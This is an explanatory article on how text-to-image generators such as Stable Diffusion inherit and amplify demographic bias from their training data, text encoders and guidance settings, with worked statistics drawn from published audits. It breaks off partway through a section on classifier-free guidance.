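# Residual bias in debiased image generation and the role of training data curation

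## How image generators work and how their bias is measured

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Imagen. Developers train these programs on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, each paired with the text that appeared beside it. This data is imbalanced, meaning that some groups appear much more often than others and some appear mostly in certain roles. A generator trained on imbalanced data tends to repeat the pattern. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) gave one version of Stable Diffusion a neutral prompt, which asked for a portrait photo of a lawyer without naming a gender. About 95 percent or more of the usable pictures showed men.

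Researchers and companies have tried to correct such skews with mitigations, which are changes to the data, the model, the sampling procedure or the prompt. An inference-time mitigation acts only during image generation and leaves the model's trained weights unchanged. Residual bias is the bias that can still be measured after mitigation. How much remains depends on the method and on training data curation, which means choosing, removing, relabelling or reweighting the images and captions a model learns from. The measured amount also depends on how researchers count the people in the images and what they compare the count with.

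### From noise to picture

Most image generators of recent years are diffusion models, and their training begins by destroying pictures. Take a photograph, add a little random noise, then a little more, and carry on for T steps until nothing of the photograph remains. In the notation of Roos and colleagues, each step is

x_t = √α_t · x_(t−1) + σ_t · ε, with α_t = 1 − σ_t²

where x_t is the picture after t steps, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_t sets how much of it enters. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual noise, averaged over the training set. The averaging matters for bias, because a kind of picture that fills more of the training set contributes more to the average.

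To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise and repeats, from t = T down to 1,

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t · ε

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction and ᾱ_t is the product of the α values up to step t. Each pass removes a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a smaller amount of new noise. Rules of this kind are called samplers. The original typically took a thousand steps, but later ones can take as few as 20, and some add no new noise.

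Stable Diffusion runs the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image. The paper behind it, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), uses a pair of networks called an autoencoder. One network compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and the other reconstructs the image from it. Denoising the latent takes far less computation than denoising the pixels. The paper also added cross-attention layers, which let the words of the prompt influence the denoising network.

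A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that the image generator can use. *CoCoNO* (2024) describes a process in which the model encodes the prompt, draws a random latent, denoises it T times under the influence of the encoded prompt, and decodes the result. The encoder is often CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place a picture and a fitting description close together in one space. CLIP is also used to filter training data and classify finished images, so a skew in CLIP can enter at several points.

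Because the starting noise is random, one prompt yields a different person each time. Showing a skew in who appears therefore requires many pictures. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, kept the starting noise fixed and replaced one neutral wording of the prompt with another. In some pairs of pictures, the person's gender changed while the pose stayed the same.

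### Classifier-free guidance

Most text-to-image systems use one more device, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the program now and then replaces the caption with an empty one, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At every sampling step it makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

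ε̃ = ε(x, ∅) + s · [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x, ∅)]

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect. At s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the result also moves away from the unguided prediction. If the model predicts 0.50 for some value without the prompt and 0.60 with it, a scale of 7 gives 0.50 + 7 × 0.10 = 1.20, far outside the range between them. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) · ε(x, prompt) − w · ε(x, ∅), where w = s − 1, so a guidance scale of 3 in one paper can be a scale of 4 in another.

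The point of the exercise is to trade variety for fidelity. In the ideal case, guidance draws pictures from a distribution proportional to

p(picture | prompt) · p(prompt | picture)^w

so that pictures from which one could easily guess the prompt become more frequent and unusual ones rarer. Ho and Salimans warn that a trained network need not behave this way exactly, since the difference between its two predictions does not in general correspond to any real classifier. Their toy example with three clusters of points still shows the tendency: stronger guidance pushes each cluster away from the others and packs most of it into a smaller region. If the typical lawyer in the data is a man, this is a worrying property, and Roos and colleagues did find that skew rises with the guidance scale.

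### The training sets

The two public data sets that matter most for research on bias are LAION-400M and LAION-5B. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the larger one. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt-text, the short description a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. Then they used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its text, and discarded English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This removed around 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

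A classifier flagged 3 percent of the images in LAION-5B as sexual. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged these images but left them in so that users could decide what to do with them, and advised against using the dataset in deployed products without carefully examining the resulting biases. Apart from an attempt to remove illegal content, LAION-5B is unfiltered data, meaning web-scraped pairs from which nobody has removed sexual, violent or hateful material. CLIP had been used to select the pairs, but only for how well the text matched the picture.

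LAION-400M is an earlier and smaller collection from the same source. Both sets consist of links, some of which stop working over time. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the roughly 376 million pairs they had recovered in September 2022.

Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B. CompVis, the research group that released the first versions, lists the training data for each, as does the *stable diffusion* page on Hugging Face, which hosts the weights. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* and *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base* page list the data for the second generation.

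| Version | Training data |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | The English pairs of LAION-5B, then a high-resolution subset |
| 1.2 | Continued from 1.1 on images with a high predicted aesthetic score |
| 1.3 | Continued from 1.2 on the same images, with 10% of captions dropped for guidance |
| 1.4 | Continued from 1.2 on a later aesthetic subset, with 10% of captions dropped |
| 2.0 | Trained from scratch on a subset without images that a classifier scored above 0.1 for pornographic content |
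| 2.1 | Continued from 2.0 with that threshold loosened to 0.98 |

Version 1 of Stable Diffusion was trained on images selected by language, resolution, watermarks and visual appeal. Version 2.0 was the first in the series with a strict filter on sexual content. Newer versions use a different denoising network, but the older ones remain useful to researchers because anyone can inspect their training data.

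### What counts as bias

Representation bias and depiction bias are often confused. Representation bias is a skew in which groups appear when the prompt is neutral. Depiction bias is a difference in how people of different groups are shown, such as in their pose, activity or clothing. A generator that returns 50 male and 50 female doctors has no representation bias by gender. But if the men are operating and the women are smiling at the camera, it has depiction bias, which counting the men and women would not detect.

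This is one reason to distrust any single score. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) noted that the field then had no standard measure of bias. They proposed three: how evenly objects are spread over the outputs, how often a picture adds or omits objects relative to the prompt, and how often it misses the prompt entirely. Their simplest result is a count of words in captions of pictures made from gender-neutral prompts. The word "man" appeared 1,326 times and "woman" 940 times for Stable Diffusion, compared with 2,033 and 536 for another model, Kandinsky.

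A head count measures bias only when it is compared with a baseline. Researchers use three baselines: equal shares for every group, the make-up of the real workforce, and the make-up of the training data. Suppose 74 of the 100 pictures a generator returns for an occupation show men, while men hold 72 percent of the real jobs and appear in 85 percent of the matching training images.

| Yardstick | Expected share of men | Gap |
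|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +24 points |
| Labour statistics | 72% | +2 points |
| Training data | 85% | −11 points |

The pictures are badly skewed by the first measure and about right by the second. By the third, the generator is less biased than its training data. Something similar happens with real models. Teo and colleagues examined StyleGAN2, an older type of image generator, trained on photographs of celebrities. About 64 percent of the faces it generated were female, 14 points above parity, but across a wider list of attributes they found it less biased than its training set.

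A target of equal shares requires no outside data, but it depends on how the categories are drawn. With seven racial and ethnic groups, the target for each is 14.3 percent of the pictures. Merging East Asian and Southeast Asian into one group lowers their combined target from 28.6 to 16.7 percent.

Labour statistics base the target on the workforce of one country in one year. They provide no target for a prompt such as "a person", and they treat existing inequality as correct. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues used US figures for 146 occupations, in which women make up 47 percent on average. Among image captions that mentioned a gender, women accounted for 38 percent with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33 percent with version 2 and 20 percent with DALL·E 2. All three figures are below both the workforce average and parity, though the gap for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 9 points against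 the workforce and 12 against parity. Averaging across occupations can also hide bias. A model that makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman would score 50 percent over the two jobs together. Calculating the absolute gap for each occupation before averaging avoids this problem.

Bias amplification is a narrower claim, that the generated images are more skewed than the images the model learned from, so the right baseline for it is the training data. Roos and colleagues rightly complain that the term is often used loosely. They measure the share of pictures that match the stereotype, ρ, and speak of amplification when ρ is higher for the model than for the data set. A model can be far more skewed than the workforce and still reproduce its training data faithfully. Fixing that model requires different data, whereas fixing one that amplifies bias requires a different way of training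 or sampling.

The skew in the training data is known exactly for data sets built in the laboratory. It is hard to obtain for LAION-5B because training captions are detailed and test prompts are short, so it is not obvious which images match the bare prompt "lawyer". Roos and colleagues declined to estimate it, and for Stable Diffusion they reported only whether the skew changed. Matching the training data makes little sense as a fairness goal anyway, since a generator that exactly reproduced an 85 percent skew would meet it.

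### A hundred pictures, counted twice

Take the 74 men in 100 pictures again, with equal shares as the yardstick. The gap is 74 − 50 = 24 points. A second batch of 100 would give a somewhat different count, and the usual approximation for the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 100) = 0.086

so the model's long-run share of men probably lies between 65 and 83 percent. The Clopper-Pearson method, which Roos and colleagues use, works from the exact binomial probabilities and is slightly more cautious at the lower end: 64 to 82 percent. Either way parity is well outside, and the skew is real.

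Suppose that after some mitigation, 58 of 100 new pictures show men, leaving a residual gap of 8 points. The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 48 to 68 percent, so the count is compatible with perfect balance and also with a gap of 18 points. The improvement is 16 points with a margin of about 13, so the mitigation very likely had an effect, but a hundred pictures are too few to show whether any bias remains. Narrowing the margin on the second count to 3 points would take about 1,040 pictures.

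These intervals cover only the random variation among images generated from one prompt. Teo and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo with the face of" and varied the words that followed. The share of women was 18.6 percent for "an individual", 22.6 percent for "one person", 26.2 percent for "a human being" and 54.8 percent for "a person". A study that used only "a person" would have reported near-parity with a narrow interval. Reducing this dependence on wording requires more prompts rather than more images per prompt.

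### When a classifier does the counting

Nobody looks through thousands of pictures by hand if a program can do it, so most studies let a classifier assign the labels. Suppose it mislabels a fraction e of the men and the same fraction of the women. If the true share of men is p, the reported share consists of the men it gets right and the women it gets wrong:

(1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) · p

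Subtracting one half from both sides shows that the reported gap from parity is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e). A classifier that errs one time in ten turns the 74 percent of the example into 69.2 percent and the 58 percent into 56.4. The gap before mitigation shrinks from 24 points to 19.2, and the residual gap from 8 points to 6.4. The relative improvement is still two thirds, but the residual bias is understated, so a method that missed a target of 7 points from parity would appear to have met it. If the mitigation also makes faces blurrier or harder to read, e rises and the measured gap falls even though the same people appear.

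Real classifiers seldom err equally on both groups, and unequal errors can distort the measured bias more. Human labellers had put the share of women in StyleGAN2's output at 64.2 percent. In tests by Teo and colleagues, a classifier that recognised 80 percent of the women and 92 percent of the men gave a figure of 53.2 percent, which hid most of the skew. Even their best gender classifier, which was right about 97 percent of the time, gave 61.0 percent.

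Running the formula backwards corrects for the classifier's errors. If the error rate e is the same for both groups, the true share is (reported share − e) / (1 − 2e), which turns the example's 69.2 percent back into 74. The version for unequal error rates brought the two StyleGAN2 estimates to 63.6 and 63.8 percent. The correction increases the gap from 50 percent, but it also widens the margin of error, from about 9 points to 11 in the example. It also requires knowing the classifier's error rates, which Teo and colleagues measured on real photographs and found to carry over well to generated images.

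They questioned the gains reported in earlier work. One reweighting method had reported a relative gain in fairness of 2.35 percent, and two later methods reported further gains of 0.32 and 0.75 percent over it, but the smallest measurement error in a comparable test was 4.98 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, since two methods measured with the same classifier share much of its error. Still, a classifier with that much error can't confirm gains below one percent unless the error is corrected for.

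### Perceived gender and perceived race

All of this assumes a true label, but none is available for people in pictures. A label of perceived gender or race records how a person or a classifier interprets someone's appearance, rather than that person's identity. Luccioni and colleagues point out that the figures in generated pictures are fictional and so have no gender or ethnicity, only features that viewers read as signs of one.

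Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images from LAION-400M and compared their labels with each other and with a classifier's. The classifier never labelled someone a woman when either person had labelled them a man, or the reverse. The disagreements about gender were over figures the people labelled unclear but the classifier labelled as a man or a woman, sometimes from clothing alone when most of the body was hidden.

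The labels for race and ethnicity were much less reliable. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two people reached 0.654 with each other and 0.638 on average with the classifier. If they used eight labels about equally often, a kappa of 0.654 means that they agreed on roughly seven images in ten. These figures may overstate the labels' reliability, because Girrbach and colleagues chose the images by the classifier's own predictions, and they note that other studies have found lower agreement. The confusions clustered among White, Latino and Middle Eastern, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian.

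The classifier therefore agrees with people almost as well as people agree with each other. That makes it a fair substitute for a human labeller, but it leaves the correction formula without a sound basis, because e is an error rate and presupposes a right answer. A gap of a few points between Latino and White figures, for example, may reflect the labeller more than the generator. The headline accuracy for gender, 97.2 percent, also calls for caution, because the test images came largely from cases on which three separate models had already agreed, which excluded the harder ones. Accuracy was 95 and 90 percent on two outside data sets, although Girrbach and colleagues attribute part of the lower result to faulty labels in that data set.

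The racial categories mix skin colour (Black, White), geography (East Asian, Middle Eastern) and ethnicity (Latino). The gender labels are binary because neither human labellers nor current models can reliably identify a third category from visual cues, so the counts leave out non-binary people. More than half of the people detected in LAION-400M had no discernible race or ethnicity, and how such unclear cases are handled changes the result. For example, if 100 pictures show 60 apparent men, 20 apparent women and 20 people whose gender is unclear, excluding the unclear cases gives 75 percent men, but the share could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent.

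Luccioni and colleagues tried to measure bias without labeling the people in the pictures. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity in 68 combinations, grouped them by visual similarity into 24 clusters, and then checked which clusters the pictures for each profession fell into. This method avoids forcing people into categories and picks up combinations of gender and ethnicity that are missed when each is counted separately. But it still relies on a model to judge similarity, so the results reflect whatever biases that model has. Setting a target for a cluster is also harder than setting one for the share of women.

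## How imbalance in the training data reaches the images

To trace a generator's skew back to its data, researchers need to know who appears in the training images and which words accompany them. Before 2025, they had this information only for parts of the LAION collections, and often only for occupations. Girrbach and colleagues labelled nearly all of LAION-400M, then tested how well counts from those labels predict who appears in Stable Diffusion's images.

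### Two hundred million boxes

A detection program called YOLO11 drew a rectangle, or bounding box, around each person it found in the images, producing 276.8 million boxes. The team set the program's confidence threshold low because they preferred false alarms to missed people. A human checker reviewed a sample of 200 images and judged the detections correct in 82.5 percent of them. In 10 percent, the program had boxed something that was not a person, and in 7.5 percent it had missed someone. The team then dropped boxes under 30 pixels on a side because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

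Three large models that process both images and text labelled a sample of three million boxes for perceived gender. For perceived race and ethnicity, they labelled seven million images whose captions contained words linked to a particular group, such as country names. Two smaller classifiers, trained on the examples where the models agreed, then labelled the whole collection.

About 42 percent of the boxes showed men and 35 percent women, with the rest mixed or unclear. About 28 percent showed White people, roughly four times as many as showed Black people, the next largest group. Only 17 percent of the images showed men and women together. Alt-text describes a whole image, so when only men are visible, every word in the caption becomes associated with men. The classifiers gave similar results for CC12M, a separate web collection of 12 million pairs, which suggests that the imbalance is common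 in scraped data.

The skew is much stronger in images whose captions contain certain words. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar" and "fraud", and compared the people in the matching images with those in the whole collection.

| Group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
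| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes. If men made up half of the baseline, a 57 percent rise would bring them to 78.5 percent. The Middle Eastern share tripled from a very low level, and White people probably remain the largest group in these images. A word search also can't be used to separate offenders from victims or police officers, but this hardly matters for training, since the model learns from the pairing of word and face whatever the reason for it.

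The tone of the captions also differs by group. Among non-neutral captions, 33 percent of those paired with images of men were negative, compared with 21 percent for women and 40 percent for Middle Eastern people. But hateful captions were more common for women, and many of the highest hate scores came from sexual content. When the team sorted machine-written descriptions of each person into topics, weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, and beauty pageants and pregnancy for White women. A generator can learn depiction bias from such pairings.

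### Predicting the model from the counts

To compare the training data with the models' output, Girrbach and colleagues took 3,710 words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept those whose image showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "A picture of a" followed by the word. They kept pictures with exactly one person of discernible gender, aiming for 100 per word and stopping after 500 attempts. The comparison covered only words found at least 100 times in the captions.

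The share of women in the training data correlated with the share in the generated pictures at 0.80 for both version 1.1 and version 1.4. A straight-line fit had an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. The same fit for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M had an R² between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which photographs the team used to probe the model.

R² compares the errors of the fitted line with the overall spread of the points:

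R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A value of 0.64 therefore means that the line accounts for 64 percent of the variance between words. The typical error is still 0.6 (√0.36) times the original spread. If the share of women varied across words with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, predictions from the data would typically be off by 18 points. That is good enough to rank words from male to female, but poor for predicting the share of women for any one word.

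Girrbach and colleagues summarise their result as showing that 60 to 70 percent of gender bias is linearly predictable from the data. This figure is an R², which measures how closely the relationship between the percentages in the data and in the generated images fits a straight line. It does not show how much of the bias the data causes, or how biased the model is. For example, if three words have 40, 50 and 60 percent women in the data and the generator returns 30, 50 and 70 percent, R² is 1 even though the generator has doubled every skew.

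The evidence is also correlational. The team compared existing models with existing data and did not retrain a generator on altered data. Society links "sailor" with men, so that link will appear in almost any large collection of web images, including the private one on which OpenAI trained the CLIP text encoder, and some of the association may have entered through the encoder. The counts come from LAION-400M, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B. The team expected the two datasets to be similar, but the mismatch probably weakens the correlation. Shared labelling errors could inflate it, because one of the three models used to label the training data also labelled the generated images. A causal link remains very plausible, because training fits the generator to image-text pairs like these, but the regression can't isolate the size of the effect.

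### The part the line misses

One possible explanation for the remaining 36 percent is indirect association. For example, if "welder" seldom appears beside a visible face but often appears near "helmet", and images captioned "helmet" mostly show men, the model could link welders with men even though a direct count finds little association between them. Girrbach and colleagues leave these indirect effects to future work.

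The relationship may also be curved, although a cubic curve raised R² by only one to three points over a straight line. The team suspects an S-shape, in which the generator pushes moderate skews in the data towards all-male or all-female output. This pattern is hard to see because many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produce mostly images of men. Co-occurrence counts do not predict these reversals, and exaggeration alone cannot explain them because it would have produced even more images of women.

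Some of the scatter is sampling error. With 100 pictures per word, the standard error on the share of women is up to 5 percentage points, and for rare words the share in the training data is at least as uncertain.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough beside people who were not White. Black people, the second largest group, make up about 7 percent of the boxes. If a word appeared in 100 captions, each for an image of one person, about seven of those people would be Black, and fewer would belong to any other minority. A share estimated from seven people is too noisy for a regression, and the weaker agreement on racial labels adds noise. The R² of 0.64 therefore applies only to perceived binary gender. Girrbach and colleagues suggest studying race with deliberately rebalanced data.

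### The amplification paradox

R² does not show whether the generator exaggerates the skews in its data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024) tested this by comparing the shares in the training data with those in the generated images. The title calls amplification a paradox because training rewards a model for matching its data, so there is no obvious reason for it to exaggerate the skews.

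They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and 62 occupations. For each occupation they sampled 500 training images whose captions contained the word. They also generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, which asked for the person's face, for a portrait, for the person smiling and for the person at work. CLIP classified the gender, and they kept only images with a single face and a confidence of at least 0.9. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, amplification is

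A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

In the paper's example, women appear in 25 percent of the training images of engineers and 10 percent of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. Averaged over occupations and prompts, version 1.4 appeared to amplify bias by 12.57 points.

Of the training captions, 59.5 percent contained explicit gender information, which neutral prompts lack. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, 68 percent of the captions of female mechanics indicated gender, compared with 30 percent of the captions of male mechanics.

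Suppose a training set holds 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of them showing women. Removing the pictures whose captions indicate gender leaves 64 of women and 560 of men, so the share of women falls from 20 to about 10 percent. A generator that draws 10 percent women amplifies the skew by 10 points relative to the full set, but by almost nothing relative to the pictures with neutral captions. The neutral subset is the fairer baseline because the test prompts don't mention gender, and a picture captioned "female mechanic" mostly teaches the model what to draw when the prompt contains the word "female".

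Seshadri and colleagues made this correction and then a second one for wording in general. They used a language model unrelated to CLIP to pick the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. A random sample of captions containing "president" includes heads of companies and sports clubs, but the generator mostly draws heads of state, and the captions closest to the prompt mostly describe heads of state too. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts, so that the two texts matched exactly, and generated ten images for each.

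| Comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender indicators | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions without gender indicators | 4.35 | 3.59 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 | not given |

The two corrections together remove about two thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4. The figure left after both corrections makes amplification look smaller than it is, because the generator can follow a caption that states the gender, and it did so 98.4 percent of the time. For captions that left gender open, amplification was 2.05 points. Paraphrased captions gave similar results, so memorised captions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

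After both corrections, the remaining amplification was 8.72 points for the portrait prompt and 1.11 points for the prompt asking for a face, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Prompt wording also affected the share of women in generated images of attorneys, which was 9.4 percent when the prompt asked for a portrait photo and 65.1 percent when it asked for an attorney at work.

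Two features of the method could make the remainder look smaller than it is. The language model that selects the closest captions has also learned stereotypes, so it may favour captions with a stronger skew. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations whose skew changed direction between data and output, so a generator could turn a mostly female occupation mostly male without adding to the average. Girrbach and colleagues found many words that were mostly female in the data and mostly male in the pictures. Seshadri and colleagues also could not isolate the text encoder's contribution.

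This changes what a curator would have to fix, though not the images people get, since most users do write short prompts. Suppose a training set had 500 female and 500 male mechanics. If captions mentioned gender at the same rates as before, the neutral ones would belong to 160 women and 350 men, and a generator that copied that ratio would draw 31 percent women. Balancing the images is therefore not enough if captions mention gender more often for women than for men. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use.

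### Dataset size against composition

A larger collection does not necessarily dilute the bad pairings. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B, which has about two billion pairs. A language classifier flagged 0.298 percent of sampled captions as hateful in the smaller set and 0.344 percent in the larger.

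They also compared two CLIP models of the same design, one trained on each set. The models had to assign one of eight labels to 597 studio portraits: "human being", four labels for animals, or "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The model trained on the smaller dataset labelled 14 percent of Black men and 21.2 percent of Black women "criminal". With the larger dataset, those shares rose to 77.4 and 41.3 percent. Because the models had to choose from mostly insulting labels, these figures are a poor guide to how often such errors happen in normal use, but the difference between the two models is large.

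The effect of more training data varies between models. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier test with 14 CLIP models in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*. With more data, the rate of "criminal" labels rose by 65 points for Black men and 69 points for Latino men in the larger models, but fell by 20 and 47 points in smaller ones.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) also report in *Data Matters Most* that the larger LAION set increased bias, but their figures are mixed. They measured gender and racial gaps in how often models attached labels about crime, warmth and competence to people's photographs. Across two model sizes and two sets of test images, there are 24 comparisons between the smaller and larger LAION sets. The gap was wider with the larger set in 14 of them and narrower in 10.

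Changing the source of the data while keeping its size constant had larger effects in some tests. One comparison used two large models, one trained on OpenAI's private 400 million pairs and the other on LAION-400M. On balanced portraits, the OpenAI model gave crime labels to one gender 23 percent more often than to the other, while the LAION model did so more than three times as often. For race, the OpenAI model had the larger average gap between groups, at 528 percent compared with 276 percent for the LAION model. These ratios are unstable because the LAION model gave crime labels to only 3 percent of the portraits. They still suggest that composition matters independently of size, but OpenAI's data is private, so outsiders can't check which difference in it was responsible.

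Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They tested 103 generators released between August 2022 and December 2024 and found that general-purpose models became less biased over the period, while models tuned for art or anime became more biased. For example, the mismatch between requested and depicted objects fell from 0.56 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.53 in version 2.1 and 0.49 in the large model of version 3.5. However, Stable Diffusion XL did worse than version 1.4 on the combined score.

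This does not contradict the LAION audits, because Vice and colleagues use "bias" in a different sense. They applied the three measures described earlier to 300 pictures per model of randomly chosen objects, not people, so a generator that made every doctor a man could still score well.

Neither line of work isolates curation as the cause. The larger LAION set also used a looser CLIP filter, with a threshold of 0.28 instead of 0.30. Size and selection changed together, so the extra hateful captions could come from either change. Vice and colleagues credit larger datasets and better captions for the improvement, but the newer generators also have different architectures, text encoders and samplers, and the study did not vary these one at a time.

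Surveys of many CLIP models offer somewhat better evidence. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues) examined 131 models trained on 26 datasets and found that the choice of training data predicts a model's social biases. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on more data more closely reproduce people's biased snap judgements about faces.

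*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the newest and largest survey, covering 194 models. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on the group of images it handled worst. In one test, the models had to recognise cars as urban or rural types despite misleading surroundings. Models trained on a curated set of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7 percent, while models trained on a similar amount of raw web data averaged 54.1 percent. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone.

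Their other figures make that doubtful. The winning dataset combined filtering with dataset reinforcement. A filtered set of the same size without reinforcement averaged 62.8 percent, about the same as the loosely filtered English part of LAION-5B at 62.2. A cleaner comparison is between a pool of about a billion web pairs and an equally large set that a CLIP filter selected from the same source. On the car test, both averaged 62.0 percent. On a test of hair colour, where the hardest cases are usually blond men, the selected data raised the average from 52.7 to 81.1 percent. Selection thus greatly reduced an error tied to gender but not one tied to scenery, although the averages include models of different designs.

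These models classify images rather than generate them. To run an equivalent test on image generators, researchers would train one architecture on equally large selections from a single pool, with the same text encoder and sampler, and count the people in the generated images.

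## Bias added by the text encoder and the sampling settings

Balancing an image generator's training images controls only part of what users see. The denoising network receives each word in a prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a text encoder. The encoder learned from other data, so its embedding for "nurse" can be closer to "woman" than to "man" even if half the nurses in the generator's own training images are men. The sampling settings can shift the result again after training.

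### Balanced images with a biased embedding

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, derived a limit on how much the pictures for two prompts can differ when their embeddings are close. Let d be the distance between the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman nurse", and let L be the most that the network's output can change per unit of distance. Over a denoising process of length T,

TV ≤ √T · L · d

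where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two prompts give to any set of pictures. If the right-hand side is 0.05 and "woman nurse" always yields women, at least 95 percent of the pictures for "nurse" must show women too. Real embeddings will rarely be that close. Kuchlous and colleagues themselves call the condition extremely strong, and once the right-hand side exceeds 1 the bound rules out nothing.

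They then looked for the effect in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Across 146 professions, the share of men in the pictures rose mildly the closer the profession was to "man" in CLIP's embedding. But the training images are also skewed, and CLIP was used to classify the pictures by gender, so this correlation can't isolate the encoder's effect. To separate that effect from the training data's, the team trained a small diffusion model from scratch on data they had balanced themselves.

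One study used Stable Diffusion to make 36,000 training pictures of nurses, philosophers and generic people, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each class. The prompts kept skin colour, hair colour, clothing and background the same for both genders within a class. The study used w2vNEWS, a set of word vectors with well-documented gender bias, as the embedding. Each picture had several labels in training, such as "man", "nurse" and "person" for a male nurse. The first two columns of numbers below give the cosine similarity between the words, which is higher for closer vectors.

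| Word | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Women in training pictures | Women in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.255 | 0.441 | 50% | 59.6% |
| Person | 0.534 | 0.547 | 50% | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 0.290 | 0.176 | 50% | 44.6% |

Most of the generated nurses were women, and 55.4 percent of the generated philosophers were men. A network that fitted the training data perfectly would have drawn both genders equally often, whatever the vectors were. The skew probably arises because a network doesn't learn each word separately. Every picture labelled "woman" shows a woman, and some of what the network learns for that word carries over to words with similar vectors.

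The experiment was small, though. The team had the resources to train only on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and some of the output contained no recognisable person. Two reviewers discarded the unclear pictures and agreed on a label for the rest. From 170 pictures per word (200 according to the caption of the results table), they kept 109 of nurses, 130 of philosophers and 139 of generic people. The 95 percent margin of error is about 9 points for each occupation, so the result for philosophers is compatible with an even split and the result for nurses is borderline. The 15-point difference between the two occupations has a margin of about 13 points, and is better evidence that the output follows the vectors.

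The discarded pictures add more uncertainty. The share of women among nurses would be 38 percent if all 61 discarded pictures of nurses showed men, and 74 percent if they all showed women. The prompts gave women long hair and men short hair, which may have made women easier to recognise in a tiny picture. But that alone would have raised the share of women in every class, and the share did not rise in every class.

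The experiment makes it plausible that a biased embedding can skew a generator trained on balanced images, which is one reason to fine-tune text encoders. It does not show how much CLIP adds to the skew of Stable Diffusion. Ten points is small compared with the skews that full-size generators show for many occupations, and word vectors are a much cruder encoder than CLIP.

### How guidance shifts the shares

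Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt, so it exaggerates any difference in gender between them. A calculation with two groups shows how much. Let o_∅ be the ratio of men to women when the prompt is empty, and o_1 the ratio with the prompt at a guidance scale of 1. Suppose for simplicity that all pictures of the same gender fit the prompt equally well. In the ideal case, the ratio at scale s is then

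o_s = o_∅ · (o_1 / o_∅)^s
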